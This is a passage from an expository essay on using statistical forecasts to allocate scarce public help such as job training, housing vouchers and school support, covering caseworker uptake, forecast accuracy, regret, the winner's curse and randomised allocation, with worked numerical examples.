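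In 2005, the researchers randomly gave about half of the regular caseworkers in 21 employment offices access to the system. Caseworkers remained free to choose any programme. In Geneva, those with access hardly ever opened the forecasts. In the other regions, they chose the top-ranked option for 12% of their job seekers, the same share as caseworkers who couldn't see the ranking. Both groups chose one of the options marked as best, including the top-ranked one, for 29%.

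Caseworkers looked at the forecasts for only 37% of the job seekers whose forecasts they could see. But if looking had raised the share of choices that matched the system's recommendations by 20 percentage points for those job seekers, the overall share would still have been about 7 points higher than in the other group. The recommendations also clearly differed from the choices caseworkers were already making. Behncke and colleagues suspect that caseworkers trusted their own judgement more, or feared that the system would later restrict their freedom.

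Some caseworkers may also have disagreed with its aim. When researchers asked Swiss caseworkers about their main goal for low-skilled clients, about 40% said improving the client's personal situation, 35% said long-term employment and 25% said a quick return to work. Swiss law gives most weight to a quick return. A caseworker who wanted to help a client recover from a crisis had little reason to follow a forecast of how many months the client would spend in work.

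Because the caseworkers' choices didn't change, the trial could not show whether following the forecasts would have helped. It does show that predicted gains depend on what staff do. An agency whose staff follow half of a system's recommendations won't necessarily get half of the predicted gain. It will get none if they follow only the recommendations they already agreed with, and it could get more than the full predicted gain if they depart from the system only when they know something important that the records leave out.

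An agency can take the choice away from staff, as the American system for new unemployment claimants does. It ranks claimants by their risk of using up their benefits and automatically refers those at the top until the places run out. This ensures that the rule is followed, but it wastes what caseworkers know about their clients and may damage caseworkers' motivation. Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers a bonus for following the recommendations during a pilot, so that researchers can find out whether the system works. Canada abandoned a similar system before using it, partly because staff saw it as a threat to their jobs.

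Sometimes, though, staff have good reason to ignore a system. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used sepsis model that, in an outside test, raised an alert for 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Doctors who receive that many alerts may begin to ignore even the correct ones.

### Detecting the changes and foreseeing them

The most reliable check is to keep a randomly chosen group under the old rule and compare outcomes. If half of the doctors in the cancer example had continued to treat everyone, 50% of their patients would have survived, compared with 40% of the other doctors' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising doctors or other carers in this way. Comparing patients before and after the launch is less reliable, because other policies may change at the same time. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that randomised trials can be expensive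 and take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

The comparison group has to be separate enough to escape the new rule's effects. The Swiss researchers randomised caseworkers instead of job seekers because a caseworker who saw forecasts for some clients might have applied what they learned to the rest. In Colombia, comparing families within one municipality would have been little use if the same officials were changing answers for both groups, so the government would have had to keep whole municipalities under the old rule.

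Re-estimating the forecasts after launch can show for which people they are no longer accurate. But the agency has to re-estimate the effects of each option as well as people's risks, which is possible only where similar people still receive different options. It should also monitor the distribution of the inputs, because a sudden pile-up of scores just below a cut-off becomes visible within months, long before anyone knows how recipients have fared.

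An agency can foresee some changes. A strict cut-off will leave no overlap in future records. The agency can also work out whether caseworkers will have enough time for a new mix of clients. It can ask who would gain from a false answer and who fills in the form, although this reveals the likely direction of any cheating better than its extent.

In *Does this policy work here?*, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) advise planners to look for support factors by writing down each step that leads from a policy to its intended outcome. They suggest listing what each step needs, what could stop it ("derailers") and what could protect it ("safeguards"). In Bangladesh, planners would have had to ask who decides what a child eats. Evaluators learned about the role of mothers-in-law from anthropological literature, so the planners could probably have learned about it too.

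Other responses are much harder to predict. When Barbados taxed sugary drinks to reduce consumption, manufacturers found cheaper ways to make them and didn't need to raise prices as much. Cartwright and colleagues doubt that anyone could have guarded against this in advance. The Air Force Academy's records gave little indication of whom students would choose as friends in a new kind of squadron. To learn about responses like these, an agency has to try the new rule, ideally in a few places first.

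## How accurate individual forecasts are and how accurate they need to be

Forecasts of people's lives are often inaccurate even when the allocation rule stays the same. The best-known evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families, such as a child's grades and whether the family faced eviction (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). The teams used data from a study that followed more than 4,000 families for 15 years from a child's birth (*The Unpredictability of Life*, Nautilus, 2024).

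The best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a four-variable benchmark model. The size of the errors depended strongly on which family the teams were making predictions for and only weakly on the method. Because so many teams did badly on the same families, a better method probably won't help much with the same data, though today's models may find patterns that all the teams missed.

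Researchers usually measure accuracy in such tasks by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. It is 1 if every forecast is right and 0 if the forecasts do no better than predicting the average for everyone. For yes-or-no outcomes, forecasts with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose half of the families have a 30% chance of eviction and the other half a 10% chance, and nobody could know more than that. Forecasts of 30% and 10% have an R² of only 0.06, yet an agency could use them to identify the half with three times the risk of the other.

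### Where the errors come from

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) followed up the Challenge with long interviews in 40 of the families. It concludes that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Lundberg, one of its authors, described two sources of error to Nautilus. Irreducible error comes from events that no one could have predicted from the data, such as the death of a parent during a child's teenage years. Learning error arises when an algorithm has so many variables that it picks up the wrong pattern, and more data can reduce this error.

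*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to calling any outcome unpredictable in itself, because predictability always depends on the information available. A parent's death may be unpredictable from family surveys but predictable from data that include the parent's medical records. This seems right, and it means that a low R² depends on what an agency's records contain as much as on the clients themselves.

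Some newer work uses population registers, which cover far more people than surveys do. Life2vec, a model trained on Danish registers, predicted early death and some personality traits better than standard methods. *Life Sequence Transformer* (Cabezas and Montorsi, 2025) trained a similar model on 1.65 million Italian work histories. Each history was a sequence of coded entries, such as the month a job began, the sector and the pay, and the model learned to predict the next entry. It was right 62% of the time with no earlier years of history and 70% of the time with ten.

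These percentages are for an easier task than the Challenge's, which helps explain why they look so much better. The entries follow a fixed order, and someone who stays in the same job produces nearly the same entries every year. The researchers also left out people with very little attachment to the labour market, whom an employment office worries about most. But they trained a small model on a single graphics card, so 70% is unlikely to be the limit.

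An allocator needs to forecast the resource's effect on each person, and these forecasts can be more or less accurate than forecasts of outcomes. If a parent's unexpected death lowers a girl's grades by the same amount with or without tutoring, it makes the forecast of her grades less accurate but not the forecast of what tutoring would add. Such shocks still make effects harder to learn, because they add noise to the comparison between tutored and untutored children.

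### An accurate warning system in Wisconsin

Accurate forecasts can also achieve little. In 2012, Wisconsin introduced a system that predicts which pupils are at risk of not finishing high school. It was meant to address racial disparities and raise graduation rates among underserved students, according to *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025). An evaluation led by Juan Carlos Perdomo found that the predictions were accurate but that graduation had improved little, as summarized in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024). The evaluators also pointed out that risk scores draw on information about the pupil's surroundings, such as the school.

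A score can be accurate without distinguishing between classmates. Suppose two schools have 100 pupils each, and 40 drop out of one and 5 out of the other. A score that gives every pupil their school's dropout rate has an AUC (the measure of ranking accuracy from the cancer example) of 0.75. This score can't help a teacher decide which pupils in a class need attention, even though many people would call it a decent model. The state could also have found the struggling school by looking up its graduation rate.

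Other possible reasons why accurate scores made little difference are that teachers already knew who was struggling or had no effective help to offer. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that judging the system requires knowing how much better it finds pupils at risk than existing practice does, and whether money for teacher training or better facilities would have raised graduation rates more.

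### When an error costs something

The loss from a wrong allocation is usually called regret. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, define it as

regret = value of the best possible allocation − value of the chosen allocation,

where the value is the total gain of the people who receive the resource. Suppose an office has three training places for five applicants. The table gives the number of percentage points by which a place would raise each applicant's chance of a job, along with two sets of forecasts:

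| Applicant | True gain | Rough forecast | Precise forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 25 | 39 |
| Ben | 30 | 45 | 31 |
| Carla | 20 | 22 | 17 |
| David | 18 | 5 | 19 |
| Eva | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The rough forecasts are wrong by 10 points on average and the precise ones by 1.2. But the rough forecasts lead the office to choose Ana, Ben and Carla, which is the best allocation. The precise ones lead it to choose David instead of Carla, which loses 2 points out of 90.

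A forecast error does harm only if it moves somebody across the cut-off between those who get a place and those who don't. The size of the errors also limits the harm. David can overtake Carla only if the errors in their two forecasts add up to at least the 2 points that separate their true gains. Jacobsen and Kohli use the same idea to put a limit on regret that counts estimation errors only for people whom the forecasts wrongly include or exclude. Mistakes about who gets a place are therefore most likely among people close to the cut-off, where they also do the least harm. The more harmful mistakes come from large errors, such as forecasting a gain of 10 for Ana.

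### Choosing groups from rough estimates

*Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) works out how much data an allocator can save. The allocator divides the population into M groups, such as schools, and can help only K of them, treating everyone in a chosen group and nobody in the others. The effect of helping each group lies between 0 and 1, and the allocator wants a total gain within a fraction ε of the best possible.

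The usual approach is to estimate the effect for each of M groups to within about ε, then choose the groups with the largest estimates. This takes about 1/ε² observations per group, or M/ε² in all, because the data needed to estimate an average grow with the square of the precision. Casacuberta and Hardt prove that M/ε observations are typically enough to choose the groups. With 50 groups and ε = 0.1, that means 500 observations instead of 5,000, ignoring constants.

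Suppose the effects of helping 50 groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the allocator can help 25 of them. The best possible total is about 18.75. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, a group can wrongly lose its place only if its effect is less than 0.1 above the cut-off, and about five groups are that close. Each replacement can be at most 0.1 worse, so the total loss is at most 0.5, or less than 3%.

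If the estimates are twice as rough, within 0.1 of the truth, twice as many groups are at risk and each mistake can cause twice the loss, so the limit on the loss is four times as high. But the allocator needs only a quarter of the data. Halving the limit on the loss therefore takes twice as much data, whereas halving the error of every estimate takes four times as much.

The argument requires that not too many groups lie close to the cut-off. Casacuberta and Hardt call a distribution of effects ρ-regular if every interval of length 2ρ or more contains at most a constant multiple of the groups it would contain under an even spread. Here ρ is the precision of the estimates, which they set in proportion to √ε. The condition fails if, for example, half of the groups have an effect of 0.48 and the other half 0.52. Rough estimates can't tell the two halves apart, and choosing at random loses nearly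 4% of the best possible total, which is too much for an allocator that wants to lose at most 1%. But the loss is still small, and the allocator could reach its target by helping about 3% more groups.

The constants matter when the tolerated loss is as large as 10%. For a bell-shaped spread of effects with half of the groups helped, the theorem requires estimates to within about 0.05, while the usual argument requires 0.025. This reduces the data needed by a factor of between four and five, not ten. In another of the paper's examples, effects cluster around 0.7 and the allocator helps a quarter of the groups. In that case, the theorem requires more precise estimates than the usual argument at a 10% loss, and it saves data only once the tolerated loss falls to about 3% or 4%.

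### What the five trials can show

Casacuberta and Hardt tested their method on the five trials Sharma and Wilder had used. They divided the participants into groups, such as 78 schools in the class-size trial, 50 groups by poverty in the Indian trial and 19 groups by body mass index among the surgery patients. They treated each group's estimated effect in the full trial as the truth, then checked how well an allocator with less information would choose. With the amount of data the theory recommends, the allocator's choice missed its target for fewer than 5% of the possible budgets on average, and helping one additional group was always enough to reach it.

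These results are encouraging, but they mostly test the mathematics. The researchers rescaled the groups' effects to run from 0 to 1 and used them as probabilities to simulate yes-or-no results, instead of drawing smaller samples of participants from the trials. A group with a rescaled effect of 0.7 produced a "yes" 70% of the time.

Real participants are less informative because each reveals an outcome under only one option. Suppose pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, and the effects of small classes range from −10 points in one school to +30 in another. If half of each school's pupils are in small classes, estimating a school's effect takes at least 16 pupils for every simulated result. The 500 observations would correspond to at least 8,000 pupils, more than twice the 3,712 whose records Casacuberta and Hardt used from the class-size trial.

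The "true" effects are also uncertain. Some groups had as few as three people who got the help and three who didn't, so much of the difference between groups was probably chance. Chance tends to spread estimates out smoothly, which makes the regularity condition easier to satisfy. The tests show that an allocator could find the groups with the best results in these trials, but not that those groups would gain most from the help next time. When groups are chosen for their high estimated gains, those estimates also tend to be too high.

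Because the method helps whole groups, it works even if nobody can predict who within a group will gain. In a school with an average gain of 10 points, half of the pupils might gain 30 and the other half lose 10. Casacuberta and Hardt's results are therefore compatible with the poor forecasts in the Fragile Families Challenge. The results can help a ministry decide which schools to support, but not which pupils a school should choose.

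### Whole schools or individual pupils

Shirali and colleagues compare two ways for an agency to spend its budget. It can buy forecasts of each person's welfare and help the worst-off individuals, or it can spend the whole budget on helping the units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, with the fewest well-off people. In their basic model, help raises everyone's welfare by the same amount, except that people who are already well off gain less or nothing. They find that individual forecasts do better only when the units are fairly equal and the budget is large.

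One of their formulas makes the comparison concrete. Let B be the budget, C the cost of helping everyone, p the price of the forecasts and r the average share of well-off people in a unit. If the units' shares are spread evenly between r(1 − g) and r(1 + g), choosing whole units is at least as good whenever

p/B ≥ r × (1 − g × (1 − B/C)).

Suppose 30% of people are well off and the budget is a tenth of what it would cost to help everyone. If the share of well-off people ranges from 24% to 36% across schools (g = 0.2), choosing whole schools is sure to be at least as good as choosing individuals by forecast only if the forecasts would use up about 25% of the budget. If the share ranges from 0 to 60% (g = 1), forecasts need only use up 3% of the budget for choosing whole schools to be at least as good, even if the forecasts are perfect. In very unequal cities, knowing which school a child attends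 already provides much of the information a forecast could add.

Jacobsen and Kohli reach similar conclusions and add that targeting units such as neighbourhoods works better than targeting individuals when individual welfare is hard to predict. They also note that receiving an anti-poverty benefit can reveal that a person is poor, while helping a whole neighbourhood reveals less about each resident. In their analysis, strict privacy protection has little effect on which approach is more efficient.

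There are good objections to allocating by unit, though:

- The model's individual forecasts predict who is badly off, not who would gain. If effects vary a lot among people in the same unit, good forecasts of those effects could do much better. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that varying effects give individual forecasts an edge, and they limit this edge by assuming that people with similar welfare gain similar amounts.
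- Forecasts can be cheap. An employment office that already keeps detailed records may pay very little for them, in which case a small advantage is enough to justify the cost.
- A badly off child in a prosperous school gets nothing. This is a serious problem for an agency that thinks need gives people a claim to help.
- Some resources don't suit whole units. Nobody could give livers to all the patients in one hospital and none to those in another.

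A sensible compromise is to divide the budget among schools by their needs and let teachers choose the pupils. Shirali and colleagues allow for this in their model, where local staff can usually avoid spending resources on those who need them least. The staff are then also making individual forecasts, but without a statistical model.

### More places or better forecasts

An agency with money to spare could buy better forecasts or more places. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with what he calls the prediction-access ratio, which is the additional benefit from slightly more capacity divided by the additional benefit from slightly better forecasts. If gains follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about

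√(share of variation explained) / share of people who can be helped.

If forecasts explain 4% of the variation in gains, the correlation between forecast and actual gains is 0.2. If the agency can help 5% of applicants, the ratio of correlation to capacity is 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. The agency should then expand capacity unless a small increase in capacity costs more than four times as much as an equally small increase in the correlation.

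Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 training places. A place raises a person's chance of a job by 10 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The office gives the places to those with the largest predicted gains:

| Places | Variation in gains that forecasts explain | Additional people in work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None (a lottery) | 5.0 |
| 50 | 4% | 7.1 |
| 50 | 9% | 8.1 |
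| 60 | 4% | 8.4 |
| 100 | 4% | 13.5 |
| 50 | All | 15.3 |

Even forecasts that explain only 4% of the variation are worth having, because using them instead of a lottery raises the number of additional people in work by about 40%. Once such forecasts are in use, adding ten places does slightly more good than switching to forecasts that explain more than twice as much of the variation. Nobody knows how to make perfect forecasts, but doubling the number of places does nearly as much good as they would.

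Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues study the same choice for an agency that wants to find the worst-off. They used German records of 274,515 jobseekers to predict how long each would be unemployed. Their model had an R² of 0.15, which they describe as typical of social predictions. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. An employment office that checked the 10% of cases with the longest predicted spells would have found 28% of these long spells, and one that checked the top 25% would have found 56%. Random selection would have found 10% and 25%. The office would have had to check about 40% of all cases to find three-quarters of the long spells.

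"The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off" concludes that better prediction is a "first and last-mile effort", which helps most when an agency knows almost nothing or when its system is already nearly perfect. In between, where most real systems are, raising capacity by one percentage point usually finds more of the worst-off than raising R² by 0.01. The paper also compares its model with a decision tree small enough to fit on one sheet of paper. The tree's R² was 5% lower, and it found 1% to 8% fewer of the people at highest risk. An office might reasonably accept that loss for a rule that caseworkers can understand, or make up for it by checking a few more people.

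These ratios have limits. Perdomo assumes that the help benefits most people, that the planner knows the costs, and that the statistical model is correct. If the help harms some people, forecasts are also useful for excluding them, and added places may go to people who would be better off without help. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count the people an office finds, but finding them is useful only if the office can then offer them effective help. Some agencies also can't expand. A transplant service can't buy more livers, so better forecasts may be one of the few ways it can improve.

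### The cost of waiting

Agencies can also get better forecasts by observing people for longer, but some people will suffer the bad outcome in the meantime. Suppose 100 families are at risk of losing their homes over the next three years. Each year, 20 of them have a 50% chance of losing their home and the other 80 have a 5% chance. The city has 20 vouchers, each of which removes the risk for one family.

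If the city acts at once on rough forecasts and half of the vouchers go to high-risk families, it can expect to save 10.2 homes. If it waits a year and then identifies every high-risk family correctly, ten of those families will already have lost their homes. It can then give vouchers to the other ten and to ten low-risk families, which saves 8.5 homes. A lottery at the start would save 5.8. In this example, acting at once on rough forecasts saves more homes than either holding a lottery or waiting a year for perfect forecasts.

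*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that a ranking of the people who remain can get worse over time even as the forecast for each person improves. The people at highest risk are the easiest to identify, but they are also the first to drop out, and the rest are harder to tell apart. Waiting is therefore least attractive when risks are very unequal. A larger budget also favours acting earlier.

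One paper on when to allocate help says that an agency with fully effective help rarely needs to wait past the halfway point of the period. Its theorem is weaker for short periods. If the agency can help a tenth of the people, the theorem's limit on waiting is at least eight time steps after the halfway point, so it rules out nothing in a ten-step problem. The paper's simulations, based partly on American data about school dropouts, support acting early more directly. The paper also assumes that each person's risk stays the same until help arrives, and it stresses that its results don't favour early or late action in any specific setting.

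### Lotteries and letting people choose

A lottery needs no forecasts, and how much value it loses depends on how much people's gains differ. In Jacobsen and Kohli's model, where everyone except well-off people gains the full amount, a lottery loses at most a share of the possible value equal to the share of people who are well off. If 10% of applicants are well off, it loses at most 10%, so even perfect forecasts can add little. The loss is larger if a few people would gain a great deal, as in the voucher example. A lottery also gives everyone the same chance, which is a good reason to use one among people whose forecasts are too close to tell apart. In the German study, the computer chose at random among cases with the same forecast at the cut-off.

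Another option is to let people select themselves, because they often know things about their situation that aren't in any record. In Mueller and Pearl's drug example, letting each man decide raised survival from 49% to 70%. When there are too few places for everyone who wants one, an agency can ask applicants for some effort, such as attending an information session, and draw lots among those who come.

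Suppose 20 of 100 job seekers would gain 30 points from a course and the other 80 would gain 5. A lottery among all 100 would yield an average gain of 10 points per place. If 80% of the first group and 25% of the second attend the session, a lottery among those who attend would raise the average to about 16 points without a statistical model.

Requiring the session works only if the people who would gain most are also more likely to attend. If they are mostly single parents who can't find childcare, the attendance rates could be reversed, and the average gain would fall to about 7 points, below that of the simple lottery. People may also misjudge what a course would do for them, or not hear about it. To test whether the requirement helps, an agency can waive it for some applicants, chosen at random, and compare how much participants gain with and without it.

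## What data make the forecasts reliable

Forecasts of how people would fare under each option are reliable when the data behind them meet six conditions. An agency can check each condition, at least in part, before relying on a forecast.

1. A random draw, or a rule with known odds, decided who received what. Otherwise the people who got one option may have differed from the rest to begin with (confounding). The agency can compare the groups on characteristics it recorded beforehand, which should differ only by chance after a fair draw.
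2. Every option was tried on every kind of person who might now receive it (overlap). Where this fails, the forecast is an extrapolation. The agency can count the cases for each combination of person and option and look at the smallest counts.
3. There are enough cases. The agency can calculate in advance how small a difference its data could reveal.
4. The records contain characteristics that predict how people respond to the help. Age may predict who finds work without predicting who gains from a course. The check is whether people with high predicted gains really gained more.
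5. The agency followed outcomes for the whole horizon and for everyone. If people who do badly under an option tend to vanish from the records, the option looks better than it is. The agency can compare the share of people lost under each option, then recalculate the results with all of them counted as failures and again as successes.
6. The agency tested the rule on people whose data it did not use to build the rule. The easiest way to ensure this is to set some records aside at the start and open them only once.

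### Why differences between groups need so much data

An allocator needs to know whether help works better for some people than for others. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and it is much harder to detect than an average effect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2018) derives the factor in the title.

Suppose N job seekers take part in an experiment and half of them get a training course. Let σ be the standard deviation of their outcomes. The estimated average effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 people each, so its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is

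√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

To find out whether the course helps parents more than others, the office has to estimate the effect in each group and subtract. If half of the job seekers are parents, this involves four averages of N/4 people each, and the standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. Gelman's second step is to assume that the difference between the groups is half the size of the average effect. It is then four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so making up a factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

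For a course that raises the employment rate from 40% to 60%, the standard deviation of the outcome, σ, is about 0.5. An experiment with 196 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point average effect at the usual level of significance. If the effect is 25 points for parents and 15 for everyone else, an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference requires 3,136 people. With only 196, the chance is 10%, and a significant estimate would be misleading because only an overestimate can reach significance in such a small sample. The significant estimates would average about 35 points, more than three times the true difference.

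How many more people an experiment needs to detect a difference between two groups' effects than to detect the average effect depends on the relative size of the two. Gelman (2023), in a follow-up post with the same title, gives other examples. If the effects are 30 and 10 points, the difference equals the average effect, and detecting it takes 4 times as many people. If they are 40 and 0, detecting the difference takes no more people than detecting the average.

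An allocator also needs less data if it only has to put the right group first. If the effect is 25 points for parents and 15 for the other group, the office would rank parents first 76% of the time even with the 196-person experiment, and 92% of the time with four times as many people. This is why good allocations need less data than good estimates, as Casacuberta and Hardt found. But the office still wouldn't know how much it gains by putting parents first.

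### The winner's curse

Picking the groups with the best results makes a programme look better than it is. Suppose an agency tries a programme in 100 groups, the true effect is 0.10 in all of them, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The top tenth of a normal distribution lies on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the ten highest estimates will average

0.10 + 1.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.19.

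If the agency then runs the programme only in those ten groups, it will expect nearly twice the gain it gets, an overestimate that statisticians call the winner's curse.

One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of all groups. If m is that average, s the standard error and τ the standard deviation of the true effects, then

shrunk estimate = m + (estimate − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²).

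The agency can work out τ because the variance of the estimates is about τ² + s². In the example, the estimates vary no more than they would by chance alone, so τ is zero and every estimate shrinks to 0.10. If the true effects also had a standard deviation of 0.05, the ten highest estimates would average 0.22. Shrinkage would halve their distance from the mean and give 0.16, which would be the true average gain for those groups. The formula works well as long as the distribution of true effects is roughly bell-shaped.

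Another remedy is sample splitting, where the agency chooses the groups with one half of the data and measures their gain with the other half. Within each half, a group's estimated gain has a standard error of about 0.07. The ten best groups in the first half will average 0.22 there but close to 0.10 in the second half, because the chance errors that raised their first estimates don't carry over. The drawback is that the agency has less data for choosing the groups.

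Splitting the data does not reliably remove the exaggeration, however, if the agency uses the second half only to fit another model and then estimates the rule's value from that model's forecasts. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that the exaggeration can remain even with random assignment, accurate models and separate samples.

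A simplified version of one of their examples has two cities, A and B. Each step of education above or below the average changes a refugee's chance of a job by 10 points in both cities, so it makes no difference who goes where. Nearly all past refugees went to B. Many statistical methods shrink uncertain estimates towards zero, and with so little data from A, such a method might estimate the effect of education at 10 points in B but only 5 in A. This uneven shrinkage would lead to the prediction that people one step below average do 5 points better in A. Assigning refugees by these predictions would send those people to A, and the estimated gain would not be real. A second sample with equally few refugees in A will lead to the same mistake.

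Bastani and colleagues also reviewed ten years of articles in the journal *Management Science*. Of the 55 that reported the benefit of a rule based on estimates from data, 53 calculated that benefit from a model's forecasts. The St. Louis housing study did the same, which is another reason to treat its predicted gain with caution.

### Valuing a rule nobody has used

An agency can avoid this problem by using only outcomes that really happened. Even if nobody has ever followed the new rule, some people will by chance have received the option it would have given them. Let Y_i be person i's outcome and p_i the probability that they would receive the option they did receive. The estimated average outcome under the new rule is

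V = (1/N) × Σ Y_i / p_i,

where the sum covers only the people whose actual option matches the rule. This is called inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose an office gave out training places by lottery, with a one-in-two chance for parents and a one-in-four chance for everyone else. It now wants to know what share of people would find work if it trained all parents and nobody else.

| Person | Received | New rule | p | Found work | Adds to the sum |
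|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid, a parent | Course | Course | 1/2 | Yes | 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2 |
| Grace, a parent | Nothing | Course | 1/2 | Yes | – |
| Hana, not a parent | Nothing | Nothing | 3/4 | No | 0 |
| Ivan, not a parent | Course | Nothing | 1/4 | Yes | – |

The estimate is 2/4 = 50%. Farid counts twice because a parent had a one-in-two chance of matching the rule, so he also represents a parent like Grace, who didn't match. Over many draws, each person counts once on average, so the estimate is right on average. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights (2 for Farid and 4/3 for Hana) instead of the number of people, and gives 60%.

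Four people are far too few for a reliable estimate. The method works without a model of outcomes if the assignment probabilities are known, each person had some chance of getting the option the rule would give them, one person's assignment doesn't affect another's outcome, and the agency built the rule from other people's data. It also discards most of the data when there are many options. With 43 equally large locations, only about 23 of every 1,000 refugees would by chance have gone where a new rule would send them. The doubly robust method described earlier reduces this problem by also using a model's predictions.

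### Testing whether a ranking finds those who gain

Many agencies want a ranking of applicants and decide later how far down the list they can go. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021) developed tests for such rankings in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*. The tests work for any ranking, so they can compare those based on risk, predicted benefit or a caseworker's rule of thumb on equal terms.

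The basic quantity is the average effect among the top-ranked share u of people, minus the average effect among everyone. Suppose a course raises employment by 10 points on average and a ranking gives these results:

| Share at the top of the ranking | Average gain | Advantage over the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 points | 15 points |
| 25% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 14 points | 4 points |
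| 100% | 10 points | 0 points |

If the ranking were unrelated to who gains, the last column would be all zeros, apart from chance. Yadlowsky and colleagues plot this advantage as a curve and average it over all values of u to get one number. A plain average gives most weight to the first people on the list, which suits an agency with few places. The Qini coefficient, a measure from marketing, multiplies each advantage by u before averaging. The top 10% then contribute 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 and the top half 4 × 0.5 = 2. This weighting suits an agency that may serve a large share of applicants.

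The test uses a noisy substitute for each person's gain. In an experiment where half of the people get the course, the simplest substitute is +2 for someone who took the course and found work, −2 for someone who found work without it, and 0 for anyone without work. Like the figures for the two pupils in the class-size example, these values are informative only when averaged over many people. The test must use different people from those whose data produced the ranking, to avoid the winner's curse.

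Yadlowsky and colleagues applied the tests to two large trials of blood-pressure treatment and found no significant evidence that effects differed between patients. In a large marketing trial, they found strong evidence that the effects of some advertising campaigns differed between people. Because such differences take a lot of data to detect, the medical result doesn't prove that all patients benefit equally, but those trials would give a hospital little basis for ranking patients by predicted benefit.

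### Collecting data while allocating

An agency with too few places can produce good data through the way it allocates them, most easily by drawing lots when applicants are tied. Suppose 30 places are free, 20 applicants have vulnerability scores of 10 or more, and 40 have a score of 9. If the agency draws lots for the last ten places, each applicant with a 9 has a one-in-four chance, and the agency can estimate the effect of a place at that score by comparing the winners with the losers. The comparison doesn't measure the effect on people with higher scores, who all got a place. But any additional places would go to people at the margin, so the agency needs to know the effect on them when it considers expanding.

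Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist, Narita and Pathak (*Research Design Meets Market Design*, 2017) extended this idea to cities that assign pupils to schools centrally, as Chile does. Some pupils have priority and a lottery number breaks ties, so a pupil's chance of getting into a school depends on her own list of schools and priorities and on everyone else's. They calculated each pupil's chance from the assignment rules and compared pupils who had the same chance of admission but different lottery outcomes. They used this method to estimate the effects of charter schools in Denver.

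Many services have waiting lists, where people and places arrive at different times. For these, *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomising applicants' priority in the queue instead of who gets a place. Each new applicant enters a priority tier at random, with odds that depend on need. For example, a high-need applicant might have an 80% chance of the top tier and a low-need applicant a 20% chance. The agency then follows its usual rules, serving the top tier first and each tier in order of arrival.

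Comparing people who got a place with similar people who did not can still mislead, because the chance of getting a place also depends on when people apply. In a recession, more people apply, a smaller share of them get a place, and outcomes are worse anyway. Lee and colleagues therefore use only the variation created by the random draw. Suppose that among high-need applicants, 90% of those in the top tier get a place and 30% return to homelessness, while in the second tier both figures are 40%. Being drawn into the top tier raises the share with a place by 50 percentage points and lowers the return rate by 10 points, so a place lowers the risk of return by 10 / 0.5 = 20 points. This is the average effect for applicants whose tier decided whether they got a place.

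The calculation assumes that the tier affects people only through whether they get a place, not through how long they wait. That seems doubtful for housing, since a family that gets a flat after a year in a shelter may fare worse than a family that gets one after a month.

An adaptive experiment changes the chance of being assigned each option as results come in. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, designed one for a planner who wants to pick the best option at the end. After each wave, the planner calculates the probability q that each option is the best and assigns the next wave in proportion to q × (1 − q). If the probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%, the next wave is split 48%, 38% and 14%. An older method would split it 80%, 15% and 5%, which is better for the people in the experiment but takes longer to establish whether the leading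 option is the best.

Adaptive experiments suit outcomes that arrive quickly, such as whether a student responds to a reminder. A housing agency that counts returns to homelessness over two years would have to wait two years between waves. If the best option differs between kinds of people, the agency also needs separate odds of assigning each option for each kind, and it must record each person's odds so that it can weight their outcomes correctly.

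### The objection to drawing lots for scarce help

The usual objection to a plain lottery is that an agency should give its places to the people who need them most, and should not pass someone over to learn something. Lee and colleagues agree that passing over high-priority applicants for people with lower assessed need violates a programme's core mandate.

One reply is that a lottery doesn't reduce the number of people helped. When 40 people have the same score and there are 10 places, 30 will go without under any rule, and a draw is at least as fair as order of arrival. The argument is convincing for ties but doesn't justify giving a place to someone with clearly less need than others.

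A stronger reply is that the agency often doesn't know who would gain. The New York colleges would have done worse by reminding the students at highest risk than by choosing at random, and they could not have known this without an experiment. An agency that refuses to experiment may keep giving places to the wrong people for decades without anyone noticing.

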